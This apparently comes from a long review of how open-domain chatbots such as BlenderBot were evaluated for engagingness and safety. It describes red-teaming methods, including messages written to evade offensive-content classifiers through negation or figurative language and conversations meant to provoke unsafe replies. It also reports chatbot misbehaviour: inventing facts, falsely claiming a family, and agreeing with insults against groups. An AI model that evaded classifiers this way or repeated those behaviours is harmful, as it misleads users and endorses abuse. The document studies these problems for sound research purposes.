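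BlenderBot also invented facts. Roller and colleagues could easily provoke errors by asking about particular people. When they brought up Wojciech Zaremba, a Polish-born AI researcher, and Amon Tobin, a Brazilian electronic musician, BlenderBot described them as an Italian football player and an American singer. Factual errors were relatively rare in the crowdworkers' chats, which started from "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics. BlenderBot also often changed the subject before a topic got difficult, a habit it may have learned from the conversations between strangers in its training data. It still made some errors, such as telling a worker that the same people had made two survival games, The Long Dark and The Forest, which a judge who didn't know the games would have had no reason to question.

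FAIR built a version of BlenderBot that could look things up. One model decided whether the next reply needed knowledge. If it did, the program searched Wikipedia, a second model chose a single sentence from the results, and the chatbot used that sentence to write its reply. This version correctly identified both Zaremba and Tobin, but it won only 61% of its engagingness comparisons with Meena, 14 percentage points less than the version that made things up, and 47% of its comparisons with people.

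Roller and colleagues give two reasons: the chats rarely called for much knowledge, and the chatbot sometimes brought in facts when they weren't needed or used them wrongly. Judges were right to mark it down for the second. But they had no comparable way to reward it for being right, since neither question was about truth and most of the chats gave it few facts to get right.

A test of understanding gave similar results. In one of Google's published chats, Meena had joked that horses go to "Hayvard". Roller and colleagues tried the pun on BlenderBot. It could describe both horses and Harvard, and at one point it said it understood the joke, but its other answers showed that it didn't. In small talk, people seldom check whether the other speaker has understood.

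To see whether longer chats would help, FAIR collected 100 conversations of 28 turns and had judges compare the second halves with the usual 14-turn chats. There was no significant difference. Roller and colleagues conclude that either the chats need to be even longer or judges have to read the whole conversation. A judge who reads only the second half can't spot contradictions of the first half, but a very long transcript is hard to read for someone who took no part in the conversation. Roller and colleagues suggest keeping chats short and giving the human speaker a topic to explore in depth.

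### A narrow kind of conversation

The instructions to workers may matter more than the number of turns. Doğruöz and Skantze (2021) argue in *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* that these tests cover one narrow kind of talk. They borrowed a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation, including gossip, making plans, breaking bad news and asking a favour. The list came from an earlier study in which 48 university students kept diaries of their conversations for a week.

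Two annotators then went through 50 of the Meena chats and 50 of the chats between Google employees that FAIR had used. Both annotators classed 44 of the Meena chats and 49 of the human ones as mainly small talk. The employees were talking to another person and could choose any topic, which suggests that the set-up, rather than the workers' low expectations of a chatbot, kept the conversations so narrow.

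Doğruöz and Skantze next tried BlenderBot on 16 kinds of conversation from the list. One tester held a conversation of each kind with the 2.7-billion-parameter version, then with a person who didn't know what the study was about. The tester was to keep pursuing the purpose of the conversation even if the replies made no sense. Five judges, who thought both speakers were chatbots, compared each pair of chats on a scale from −3 (definitely preferring BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely preferring the person).

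| Kind of conversation | Average preference for a long conversation |
|---|---|
| Breaking bad news | 3.0 |
| Recent events | 3.0 |
| Conflict | 2.8 |
| Giving instructions | 2.2 |
| Asking a favour | 1.8 |
| Small talk | 1.8 |
| Making a decision | 1.4 |
| Gossip | 1.2 |
| Persuading | 0.0 |

The person did better than BlenderBot in 15 of the 16 kinds of conversation and tied with it in persuading. Judges said BlenderBot was less coherent and kept changing the subject.

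The transcripts show why. The tester proposed deciding together how to spend 1,000 dollars. BlenderBot called this a good idea, then asked about hobbies. When the tester asked how to split the money, it suggested getting a cashier's check from the bank, and soon asked about pets and mentioned a cat named Mittens. In another chat, it agreed to do the tester's grocery shopping as a favour, then offered to take the tester to the shop to pick things out. It also said it would love to learn a recipe for lentil soup, repeatedly asked what the recipe was for, and finally said it didn't want the recipe. Changing the subject, which people readily forgive in small talk, ruins a conversation when two people have something to get done.

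Doğruöz and Skantze acknowledge that this was a small pilot study. It had one tester, who knew which partner was the chatbot, and one pair of chats for each kind of conversation. The small-talk result also complicates their conclusion. If BlenderBot's near-human score had held for small talk and failed only elsewhere, the judges should have split about evenly on that pair, but they clearly preferred the person. Some of BlenderBot's poor showing must therefore have come from something other than the kind of conversation, perhaps the tester's persistence or the particular person on the other side. The transcripts are better evidence than the ratings are that BlenderBot struggled to stick to a purpose.

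Skantze and Doğruöz (2023) offer an explanation for the narrowness in *The Open-domain Paradox for Chatbots*. People decide what to say partly from what they share with the other person, such as memories, surroundings or a reason for talking. Two strangers in an empty chat window share almost nothing, so they have very little to talk about even when told to talk about anything.

Skantze and Doğruöz propose describing a situation to the tester and the chatbot, such as a decision they have to make together. This would produce more kinds of conversation, but crowdworkers would have to act out situations in which they had no stake.

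## Safety beside engagingness: adversarial tests of BlenderBot

FAIR asked judges whether they would rather talk to BlenderBot or Meena and which sounded more human. It did not ask about safety, and the chats were poorly suited to judging it. FAIR had run a safety classifier on the crowdworkers' side of each chat and removed the chats it flagged, according to Roller and colleagues. Judges therefore saw little or nothing of how BlenderBot answered an offensive person. Google had left some toxic conversations out of the Meena chats it published. It had also decided against a public demo of Meena, partly for safety reasons, according to *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021).

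### How a rare fault stays hidden

Even with nothing removed, 100 chats with seven replies each are a small sample. Suppose that a chatbot writes something seriously harmful in 1 of every 1,000 replies, at random. The probability that no such reply appears among 700 is

0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50.

So the laboratory has about an even chance of never seeing the fault. The laboratory would need about 3,000 replies, or nearly 430 chats, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A public service that sends a million replies a day would produce about 1,000 harmful ones in that time.

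If a harmful reply does appear, it hardly affects the result, because it affects only one of the chatbot's 100 chats. If judges see all the chats equally often, the chatbot's win rate falls by at most one percentage point, even if everyone who sees that chat votes against the chatbot.

A chatbot's faults depend partly on what the other person writes, and crowdworkers making small talk are politer than many users. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that about one in ten conversations with chatbots contains unprovoked abuse from the human. In another study it cites, people used almost 30 times as much profanity with the chatbot Cleverbot as with other people. Collecting more small talk would therefore be an inefficient way to look for such faults, so FAIR paid people to provoke them.

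### Messages written to fool a classifier

FAIR's researchers first tried adversarial testing on classifiers. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) started with a classifier trained to recognise offensive comments by Wikipedia editors. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would pass as safe. The researchers counted a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a "friendly conversation" with a new online acquaintance. They added the successful messages to the training data, trained a new classifier and had workers attack that one too.

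Workers could earn up to five points per round, with two attempts at each point. They averaged 4.56 points in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Each round produced 1,000 offensive messages. For comparison, the researchers also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat.

In samples of 100, profanity appeared in 13% of the ordinary offensive messages and in none of those written to fool the first classifier. The messages written to fool it more often used negation (23% against 12%) or figurative language (19% against 11%).

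The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages. F1 combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive with the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags.

| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to fool a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Also ordinary offensive messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
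| Also messages written to fool a classifier | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The first classifier scored zero because the researchers kept only messages it had missed. The useful comparison is between the classifiers in the last two rows, which were trained on the same amount of new data. Training on the harder messages greatly improved scores on other hard messages but lowered scores by a few points elsewhere.

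Then the researchers gave workers part of a conversation to continue, and the average score rose again, to 2.89. Workers could now write messages that were offensive only in context, such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" in reply to someone who has asked whether to hurt themselves. A classifier given the earlier messages as well as the last one scored 66.4 on this task, compared with 59.0 for one given only the last message.

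This produced a better classifier, but people had written all of the conversations, so the experiment couldn't show what a chatbot would say when someone tried to provoke it.

### Conversations meant to make a chatbot fail

Xu and colleagues tested chatbot safety by telling crowdworkers to talk naturally with a chatbot while trying to get it to write something unsafe. Each conversation had 14 turns, and after each chatbot reply the worker marked it as safe or unsafe. For unsafe replies, the worker also guessed how much of the population would object. Three other workers later checked the labels.

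The tests produced the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, which contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Workers labelled about 40% of the messages offensive, and chatbots wrote about a third of those. In 79% of the conversations, the chatbot wrote at least one offensive message. That figure covers ten chatbots, including several with safety measures and one the researchers deliberately made hostile, so it isn't a failure rate for BlenderBot.

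The results also depended on the workers. At first many of them swore at the chatbot, and existing classifiers easily caught this. The researchers then suggested that workers ask open questions about sensitive subjects instead. With the new instructions, the odds that the worker in the chat marked a reply as unsafe doubled, but the odds that a later checker did so rose by only about 20%. Workers who are looking for faults may be too ready to find them, so it is useful to have other people check the replies.

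Workers also improved with practice. They succeeded more often later in a conversation, apparently because they had learned that chatbot's weaknesses, and as they completed more conversations. Those who did well on their first attempt were more likely to come back. A chatbot tested by experienced workers would therefore look less safe than the same chatbot tested by beginners.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers set aside 180 conversations, 30 from each of six versions of BlenderBot. Each chatbot under test wrote the next reply to the same unfinished conversations. Three people judged whether the reply was acceptable, using the same "friendly conversation" standard as before.

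The fixed test removes differences in the workers' skill, but it is also a weaker attack because it stops after one reply, while a real attacker can read the reply and try something else. The standard for offensiveness is also limited. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States, and Xu and colleagues warn that relying on agreement between judges can miss what offends a minority. When separate workers sorted the dataset's messages into offensive and safe, their agreement was only 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

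### The people who wrote the offensive messages

The method requires some people to write offensive text and others to read it. The 2019 project collected 9,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers. Workers wrote roughly 20,000 more for Xu and colleagues' dataset, in which 42% of the conversations contain at least three unsafe messages or probing questions from the worker. Hate speech against particular groups was among the most common types of offence. At least three more workers then read each message to classify the offence.

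Some of the incentives encouraged this. In the 2019 project, the points didn't affect workers' pay, but the researchers used the scores to motivate people and gave bonuses for good effort. Xu and colleagues say it helped that successful workers returned, because this made data collection more efficient. Their return also exposed the workers who were best at provoking abuse to the most of it.

Xu and colleagues don't discuss how the work affected the workers, so the strain is a reasonable concern, but it wasn't measured. Their revised instructions may have reduced it somewhat. With these instructions, the odds that a worker's own message was offensive fell by about 30%, and the test was better at exposing failures by the chatbots.

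### Safe with friendly people, unsafe with hostile ones

Xu and colleagues first used an automatic test to see how fine-tuning on FAIR's friendlier conversations affected safety. They had each version of the 2.7-billion-parameter model reply to 2,000 excerpts from friendly ConvAI2 chats and 2,000 from Reddit discussions, then ran the 2019 classifier on the replies. The last column gives the human judgements from the adversarial test.

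| Version | Flagged replies, friendly chats | Flagged replies, Reddit | Acceptable replies, adversarial chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit training only | 8.1% | 19.3% | 57.2% |
| BlenderBot, after fine-tuning | 1.8% | 10.0% | 55.0% |

In friendly chats, fine-tuning removed more than three quarters of the flagged replies. BlenderBot looked safer than the crowdworkers, since the classifier flagged 3.9% of their messages in the same kind of conversation. But when someone had been trying to provoke it, 45% of its replies were unacceptable, and the judges thought most people would object to 12%.

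The drop from 57.2% to 55.0% is a difference of four replies out of 180 and could easily be chance. There is no good evidence that fine-tuning made BlenderBot worse under attack, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

A likely reason is that BlenderBot's fine-tuning data consisted mostly of pleasant conversations between strangers. The workers who wrote it were told to avoid toxic language, so it contained few examples of how to answer a hostile person. Xu and colleagues argue more generally that a model trained only on clean data doesn't learn how to respond to hostility.

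The automatic figures are rough. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues tested the same classifier on 500 messages from Xu and colleagues' dataset, and it caught 49% of the offensive ones. It also raised false alarms, such as flagging BlenderBot for writing "I'm not much of a wine drinker. I'm more of a whiskey guy."

### A filter that changes the subject

The simplest remedy was to put a classifier between the chatbot and the user. It checked the user's message and the chatbot's proposed reply, and if it flagged either, the program sent a prepared message instead. Xu and colleagues tried both a polite apology and a suggestion to talk about a harmless topic, picked at random from a list of 1,087.

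In one test conversation, a person said they went to the park to see if they could take people's things. BlenderBot replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun. Do you have any pets?" The version with a filter asked, "How about we talk about Cheetos?"

Xu and colleagues tested several classifiers, including a new one whose training data included their adversarial conversations. Another classifier detected sensitive topics such as politics, religion, drugs and medical advice. The win rates in the table come from ACUTE-Eval comparisons of ordinary human-bot chats on the engagingness question. The last column shows how often each version changed the subject in those chats.

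| Version of BlenderBot | Acceptable replies, adversarial chats | Win rate against unfiltered BlenderBot | Changes of subject, ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 55.0% | – | – |
| 2019 classifier | 78.2% | 55% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier, no adversarial chats | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Classifier trained on adversarial chats | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus topic classifier | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |
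| Newer classifier, plus topic classifier | 92.2% | 50% | 8.0% |
| Topic classifier only | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |

The classifier trained on adversarial chats raised the share of acceptable replies from 55.0% to 94.4%. Judges thought most people would consider only 1 of the 180 replies unsafe, compared with 22 without the classifier. This is a very large improvement, even allowing for the small test.

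It probably overstates how well the filter would do against a new kind of attack, because the training and test conversations came from the same project, with the same instructions and many of the same chatbots. The filter also missed some familiar kinds of provocation. For example, when asked whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot said it lived in the United States and hated it there.

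An inoffensive reply can still be a bad one. Suggesting Cheetos is a tolerable answer to someone who boasts about stealing, but a terrible one to someone who says they want to hurt themselves, a situation that Xu and colleagues say they did not focus on. They conclude that future chatbots should learn to use several kinds of response, depending on the offence.

### "Baked-in" safety

When a laboratory publishes its model, as FAIR did, anyone who downloads it can leave out the filter. The filter is also a second model, so running it takes more computing power. Xu and colleagues therefore tried to train the chatbot to change the subject by itself, which they call baking in safety.

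They used the classifier only during training. Each training example consists of a conversation so far, x, and the reply that a person wrote, y. If the classifier flagged either y or the last message in x, the researchers replaced y with a change of subject. The model then learned in the usual way, by minimising

−log P(y′ | x),

where y′ is the original reply if the classifier found nothing wrong and the replacement if it did.

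The older approach was to delete the flagged examples. This keeps offensive replies out of the training data but also removes the offensive messages the chatbot needs to learn to answer. BlenderBot often copied from what people wrote to it, so a hostile user could still supply offensive words for it to repeat.

The results depended heavily on the balance between ordinary and replaced examples. In an experiment with a smaller model, replacing examples in the Reddit data cut the share of flagged replies from 15.9% to 0.05%, while deleting them cut it to 5.8%. But the model with replaced examples changed the subject so often that its replies became much less like human ones, and its word-overlap score in friendly chats fell by half. The researchers raised that score again by adjusting the mix of examples during fine-tuning.

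With the full-size BlenderBot, fine-tuning on replaced examples raised the share of acceptable replies to crowdworkers' attacks from 55.0% to 75.6%. Using the same classifier as a filter achieved 87.2%. A model trained from scratch with replaced examples scored lower than both, at 68.3%, although on Reddit conversations it had changed the subject in 97% of its replies and the classifier had flagged almost none of them. It had learned to avoid problems similar to those on Reddit, which didn't cover everything the crowdworkers tried.

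Baked-in training therefore gave partial protection that a user couldn't simply switch off. Xu and colleagues recommend the filter trained on adversarial chats where available.

### Whether safety cost nothing

Xu and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be both safe and engaging. Their main evidence is that the filtered BlenderBot won 47% of its engagingness comparisons with the unfiltered one and lost 53%, which was not a significant difference.

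The filter could have made the chatbot noticeably less engaging, or had no effect at all. Judging by which results were significant, each comparison probably had between 100 and 400 judgements. A result of 47% is compatible with a true win rate of about 37% to 57% if there were 100 judgements, and about 42% to 52% if there were 400.

Even if the two versions really were equal, the researchers would have needed about 1,050 judgements to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of more than five percentage points in either direction.

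The results were noisy, as the two topic filters show. The topic classifier alone changed the subject in 8.0% of replies and won 37% of comparisons, a significant loss. Combined with a safety classifier, it changed the subject just as often but won 50%. Xu and colleagues say they don't know why the win rates differed.

The test also had a more basic problem that more judgements would not have fixed. The filter changed the subject in only 0.3% of replies in these chats, or about two in a set of 700, so judges were mostly comparing BlenderBot with itself.

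This result is still useful, because a filter that constantly interrupted harmless conversations would have been unpopular, and this one did not. But nobody measured how engaging BlenderBot was for people who wanted to discuss an election, an illness or a painful experience, where the filter would presumably act more often. It would be fairer to say that the filter made BlenderBot much safer with hostile people without visibly reducing its engagingness for friendly ones.

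The wording of the prepared message mattered too. A version of BlenderBot fine-tuned to give the polite apology won 40% of its comparisons, a significant loss, while the one fine-tuned to change the subject won 46%. Apologizing for not knowing what to say is arguably more honest than changing the subject, but judges choosing a partner for a long conversation had little reason to value that.

### When agreeing becomes dangerous

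BlenderBot tended to agree with people, which made it pleasant in small talk but caused much of the trouble with hostile users, because it could end up endorsing insults against groups of people. When a person in the adversarial test called old people gross, BlenderBot agreed and said that it liked to play with its dogs in the park.

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect, or ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot that answered people by rephrasing their own words. They distinguish it from the instigator effect, in which the chatbot itself introduces offensive content. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that the company shut down soon after its March 2016 launch because it was producing offensive messages.

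Better training data can make a chatbot less likely to introduce harmful content itself. Keeping it from agreeing with harmful content is harder, because it has to recognise that the other person's message is harmful. A word list also can't catch a reply like "I agree with you!", which contains no offensive words.

Xu and colleagues' human judges read BlenderBot's replies in context and found 45% of them unacceptable. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues later ran the model on the same 180 conversations and checked its replies with a word list and two automatic classifiers, none of which saw the conversation. Between them, the tools flagged 23% of the replies. Replies that are offensive only in context probably account for part of the gap, though other weaknesses in the tools must also contribute.

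To test agreement more directly, they also paired social groups with insulting adjectives in 170 ways and put each pairing in three wordings, for a total of 510 statements. BlenderBot began its reply to "Women are usually foolish" with "I know, right?", but it disagreed when the statement began with "I think". A classifier given both the statement and the reply flagged 25% of BlenderBot's replies. Its verdict was the same for all three wordings of a pairing only 57% of the time, so BlenderBot's apparent opinions depended heavily on small changes in phrasing.

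Three of the researchers then read 75 replies. They mostly agreed on which ones endorsed the insult, but decided that endorsement was the wrong thing to measure. A chatbot that says it doesn't understand hasn't endorsed anything, yet a person might reasonably expect it to object.

The pursuit of engagingness cannot be blamed for all of this. DialoGPT, which FAIR had not tuned with its engagingness question, also told the would-be thief that stealing sounded like fun, and the Reddit-only version of BlenderBot did about as badly under attack as the finished one. But the evidence does suggest that the engagingness test gave FAIR no reason to correct the habit of agreeing. In friendly chats, agreeing is usually the right thing to do, and judges could not tell a chatbot that agreed for good reasons from one that agreed with everything.

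A chatbot can be dangerous without insulting anyone. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues imagine a companion chatbot that always tells people what they most want to hear, even when this feeds an unhealthy habit. They ask whether such a system would need regulation, like a drug, or whether people should decide for themselves.

### Whether a chatbot should seem human

The third problem they describe is the impostor effect, in which a person relies on a chatbot for advice it isn't competent to give. In an example they take from earlier research on voice assistants, a participant told Siri about taking a strong painkiller and asked how many drinks would be safe that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until then. In 2021 they knew of no open-source tool that could detect such situations in chatbot conversations, so their safety tests didn't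 cover this effect.

How human a chatbot sounds is therefore also a safety question. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues note that researchers often evaluate chatbots on how human or engaging they are, and that none of these methods directly considers safety. They recommend telling users plainly that they are talking to a machine, because a chatbot's human-like design can make this unclear. But a chatbot does better on ACUTE-Eval's question, "Which speaker sounds more human?", when it sounds less like a machine.

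A chatbot's reply can pass a safety filter and still be false. To illustrate baked-in training, Xu and colleagues use an example in which someone asks "how are you doing today?" and the answer is "I am spending time with my 4 sisters". Their method keeps this as a safe reply, and from a person it would be. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) lists the same sentence as an example of extreme human-like tone. Coming from a chatbot, it is a false claim to have a family, which a classifier trained to detect rudeness is not designed to catch.

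Cheng and colleagues also question whether users want this. They scored a text by asking a language model how likely it is to follow "he said" or "she said" compared with "it said":

score = log [ P(text after "he said" or "she said") / P(text after "it said") ].

Greetings score high for human-likeness and computer code scores low. Across more than 400,000 examples from datasets of human preferences and chatbot use, people tended to prefer the less human-like of two responses. In a smaller study, users said that pleasantries made answers longer and less informative, and that phrases such as "I can imagine that feeling" could mislead. The researchers then trained a model to sound less human without making it perform worse.

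However, much of this data comes from people who wanted help or information. Someone looking for company might feel differently about a chatbot that keeps saying it has no feelings.

The evidence on trust is mixed. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the warmth, competence and empathy of chatbots in more than 2,000 interactions with 115 people. People trusted chatbots more, and found them more human, when the chatbots were friendlier or showed more understanding of the person's point of view. The effects were stronger for personal subjects such as relationship advice. Competence also increased trust, so people weren't responding only to friendliness, but they can't tell from a chatbot's friendliness whether its advice is right.

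A larger study found no such general rule. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, ran two experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the second, 2,400 people in six countries talked to versions of GPT-4o that differed in how human they seemed. The most human-like version had a human name, wrote informally, varied its response times, showed warmth and asked friendly follow-up questions. People rated it 0.39 points more human on a five-point scale than the most machine-like version. But they didn't trust it more in every country, and a design that raised trust or engagement in one country could lower it in another.

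The two results don't necessarily conflict. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues limited conversations to non-sensitive subjects, while Kadambi and colleagues found the largest effects on personal ones. More importantly, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told participants they were talking to a chatbot and instructed it not to pretend to be human. Their study is good evidence that a human-like style doesn't always create misplaced trust, but it can't show what happens when a chatbot does pretend to be human, for example by claiming to have four sisters.

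Misplaced trust may matter most when people share secrets. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health and often described the conversations as personalised or non-judgmental. The researchers warn that a chatbot's human-like manner may lead users to believe, wrongly, that it has a licensed professional's duty to protect what they disclose. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) also links human-like features to both engagement and misplaced trust, and recommends keeping the chatbot's "bot-ness" explicit while preserving the benefits of a more natural manner.

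That compromise seems reasonable, because sounding natural is different from claiming a human life. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% mentioned how well it understood their point of view, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. A chatbot can follow a conversation well without inventing a dog or a childhood. On FAIR's humanness question, judges cast a single vote that covered both natural conversation and claims to a human life. A chatbot could therefore win by conversing better or by lying about itself, and no one could tell which from the win rate.

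## Five evaluation methods tried on the same chatbots

FAIR had used ACUTE-Eval both to tune BlenderBot and to compare it with Meena, so any weakness in the method could have affected both. In 2022 Smith and colleagues, two of whom had helped create ACUTE-Eval, compared it with four alternatives. They tested versions of BlenderBot that differed in a known way, such as the length of their replies. The choice of method affected the size of one chatbot's lead over another, and sometimes whether it had a lead.

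### The five methods

In four of the methods, judges either rated one chatbot at a time ("single-model") or compared two ("pairwise"), either after every reply or once for the whole conversation. The fifth was ACUTE-Eval with self-chats.

| Method | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Single-model, per turn | Talks to one chatbot and marks whether each reply is engaging, human-like or interesting |
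| Single-model, per dialogue | Rates that chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end of the same chat |
| Pairwise, per turn | Talks to two chatbots at once and picks the better reply each time |
| Pairwise, per dialogue (ACUTE-Eval) | Reads two finished human-bot chats and picks the better speaker |
| Pairwise, per dialogue, self-chat | Does the same with two self-chats |

In the pairwise per-turn method, the worker writes a message and sees two replies in random order, one from each chatbot. The worker picks one and types a reason. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, and both chatbots continue from there.

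Each chat had six messages from each side, and the worker's first message was always "Hi!" Every method compared the chatbots on how human and interesting they seemed and on whether workers would prefer them for a long conversation, but none assessed truth or safety.

### Length, size and fine-tuning

Each comparison was between the standard 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot and one of three variants: the same model without the 20-token minimum reply length, the 90-million-parameter version, or a 2.7-billion-parameter version trained only on Reddit. The table shows how often the standard model won.

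| Difference and question | Pairwise, per turn | ACUTE-Eval | ACUTE-Eval, self-chat | Single-model, per turn | Single-model, per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, preference | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Length, humanness | 79% | 77% | 83% | 52% | 59% |
| Size, preference | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| Size, humanness | 54% | 61% | 55% | 52% | 66% |
| Fine-tuning, preference | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |
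| Fine-tuning, humanness | 93% | 54% | 61% | 62% | 73% |

For the last two columns, judges rated one chatbot at a time instead of voting between two. To compare the chatbots, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew ratings of each at random and counted how often BlenderBot's were higher.

The length rule looked like a big improvement when judges compared two chatbots side by side, but a small one when they talked to a single chatbot. Workers who talked to one chatbot marked 70% of the longer replies and 71% of the shorter ones as engaging, though they found the longer replies interesting more often (44% against 35%). Smith and colleagues suspect that direct comparison makes the difference in length more obvious. If FAIR had relied on single-model ratings in 2020, it would have had much less reason to think the length rule was important.

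Fine-tuning produced the largest disagreement between methods. Workers who chose replies during a chat found the fine-tuned BlenderBot more human in 93% of conversations, but readers of finished chats picked it only 54% of the time. With 324 judgements, the average for ACUTE-Eval in this study, a result of 54% could easily be chance. Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone in the chat but easier to overlook in a transcript. A reader also has to work out what the person chatting meant by their last message.

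No method found a large effect of model size, but that may be specific to these two models. *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (Liu, Lange and colleagues at Amazon, 2023) compared a large and a medium version of GPT-2, an earlier language model, after fine-tuning both on Blended Skill Talk. The larger version led by 12 to 22 percentage points in three kinds of per-turn test, and each lead was significant.

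### How "winner takes all" raises a score

The 93% figure is a share of conversations, not replies. Smith and colleagues ignored the first reply in each chat and counted the conversation as a win for the chatbot that won most of the remaining five replies.

Suppose that a worker prefers BlenderBot's reply three times and its opponent's twice. There are several ways to score this conversation:

- **By reply:** 3 / (3 + 2) = 60%.
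- **By squares:** 3² / (3² + 2²) = 9/13, or 69%.
- **Winner takes all:** 100%, the same as if BlenderBot had won all five.

The researchers then average the scores of all the conversations. Small leads within conversations count as complete wins, which usually moves the average away from 50%. For humanness in the fine-tuning comparison, BlenderBot won 81% of all replies, 84% without the first reply, 88% by squares and 93% by winner takes all. The fairest comparison with ACUTE-Eval's 54% is therefore probably 81% or 84%, which is still much higher.

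Leaving out the first reply also tended to help BlenderBot. BlenderBot won only 26% of first replies against the 90-million-parameter version on the preference question, apparently because it said "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Ignoring greetings is reasonable, but the researchers chose to do so after seeing that it raised the scores of the chatbot they expected to win.

Counting conversations also gives fewer results. The per-turn comparisons averaged 231 choices each, or about 38 conversations. With so few conversations, two equally good chatbots would often finish at least ten percentage points apart.

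Smith and colleagues assumed that the standard BlenderBot was better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. That assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning, where the opponent's replies often made little sense. It's harder to defend for length, because a method that encouraged judges to favour padding would also count as more sensitive. The results show that side-by-side judges react strongly to length, but not whether longer replies are better.

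Liu, Lange and colleagues object that researchers usually don't know in advance which chatbot is better. They also say that Smith and colleagues kept collecting conversations until the results were significant, which makes it hard to know how reliably each method would find a difference. They recommend fixing the number of judgements beforehand.

### Hours, days and last impressions

Comparing two chatbots on one question took 5.73 hours of workers' time when workers chose replies during a chat, and 6.03 hours with ACUTE-Eval. The two single-model methods together took 4.39 hours per chatbot and covered all three questions. Rating four chatbots this way would take about 18 hours, while comparing all six possible pairs on all three questions with ACUTE-Eval would take about 109 hours. These figures are based on the hours Smith and colleagues used, which may differ from the hours each method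 needs for a reliable answer.

Scores from the cheaper methods varied heavily depending on the day they were collected. Smith and colleagues think the mix of workers may have changed from one day to the next, so they had workers rate all four chatbots at the same time. If a laboratory compared this week's scores for a new chatbot with last month's scores for an old one, a difference between the workers could look like an improvement in the chatbot.

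Pairwise test results also varied. Smith and colleagues divided the judgements into 45-minute blocks of work and measured how much BlenderBot's win rate changed from block to block. The standard deviation was 6 to 9 percentage points for ACUTE-Eval with self-chats, 8 to 11 for choosing replies, and 14 to 16 for ratings at the end of a chat. With winner-takes-all scoring, the standard deviation for choosing replies rose to between 13 and 24 points.

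Ratings at the end of a chat also seemed to reflect the last few replies more than the first. Smith and colleagues compared each worker's final rating with the marks that worker gave during the chat, and found that the later marks generally predicted it better. They suggest a recency effect, in which people give more weight to what they have just seen. Another possible reason is that the first replies were mostly greetings, which reveal little about a chatbot. If the recency effect is real, a chatbot that contradicts itself early and then recovers may get a better rating than one that makes the same mistake at the end.

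### Who the judges were

All the workers lived in the United States and did the tasks on weekdays between about 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Eastern time. Each worker could have only one conversation for each pair of chatbots and each question, so a few very active people couldn't decide the result.

In the per-turn tests, Smith and colleagues removed all the work of anyone who averaged fewer than three words per message, greeted the chatbot again after the automatic "Hi!", wrote several messages in capitals, repeated themselves or used offensive language. This probably removed many careless workers, though plenty of real users also write two-word messages or swear.

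In another study, Liu, Lange and colleagues paid 640 Mechanical Turk workers between $0.60 and $1 per conversation, which had to include at least ten turns. They discarded 26% of the conversations, for example because a worker had picked the first reply every time.

Finch and colleagues offered about $10 an hour to students and Mechanical Turk workers, and about $20 to workers from Surge, a company that supplies experienced annotators. All three groups had two weeks to label five conversations, but only the Surge group finished. Too few students took part, and many of the Mechanical Turk workers failed the training. The difference in pay may partly explain this, so the result doesn't show that Mechanical Turk workers couldn't do the task.

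There is less information on demographics. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans in July and August 2025, some on Mechanical Turk and some on Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. Both groups were mostly white and balanced between men and women, and the Mechanical Turk group was younger. The survey was about drones and took place several years after the chatbot evaluations, so its participants may differ from the people who judged the chatbots.

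Trained judges seem to agree with ordinary people about which chatbots are better, but they give lower scores. *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) cites results from the first Alexa Prize, Amazon's chatbot competition. Amazon employees serving as expert judges gave scores 20% lower than ordinary Alexa users did, but the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.93. Ji and colleagues say this result is hard to interpret because Amazon didn't report how many judgements it was based on.

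Experts who only read a conversation may also disagree with the person who took part. Liu, Lange and colleagues asked experts to judge the replies in 60 finished conversations, and the experts agreed only moderately with the original workers (0.44 to 0.51).

### Workers who use language models

FAIR ran all these tests before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Since then, researchers have had to consider whether workers are using a chatbot to produce their answers.

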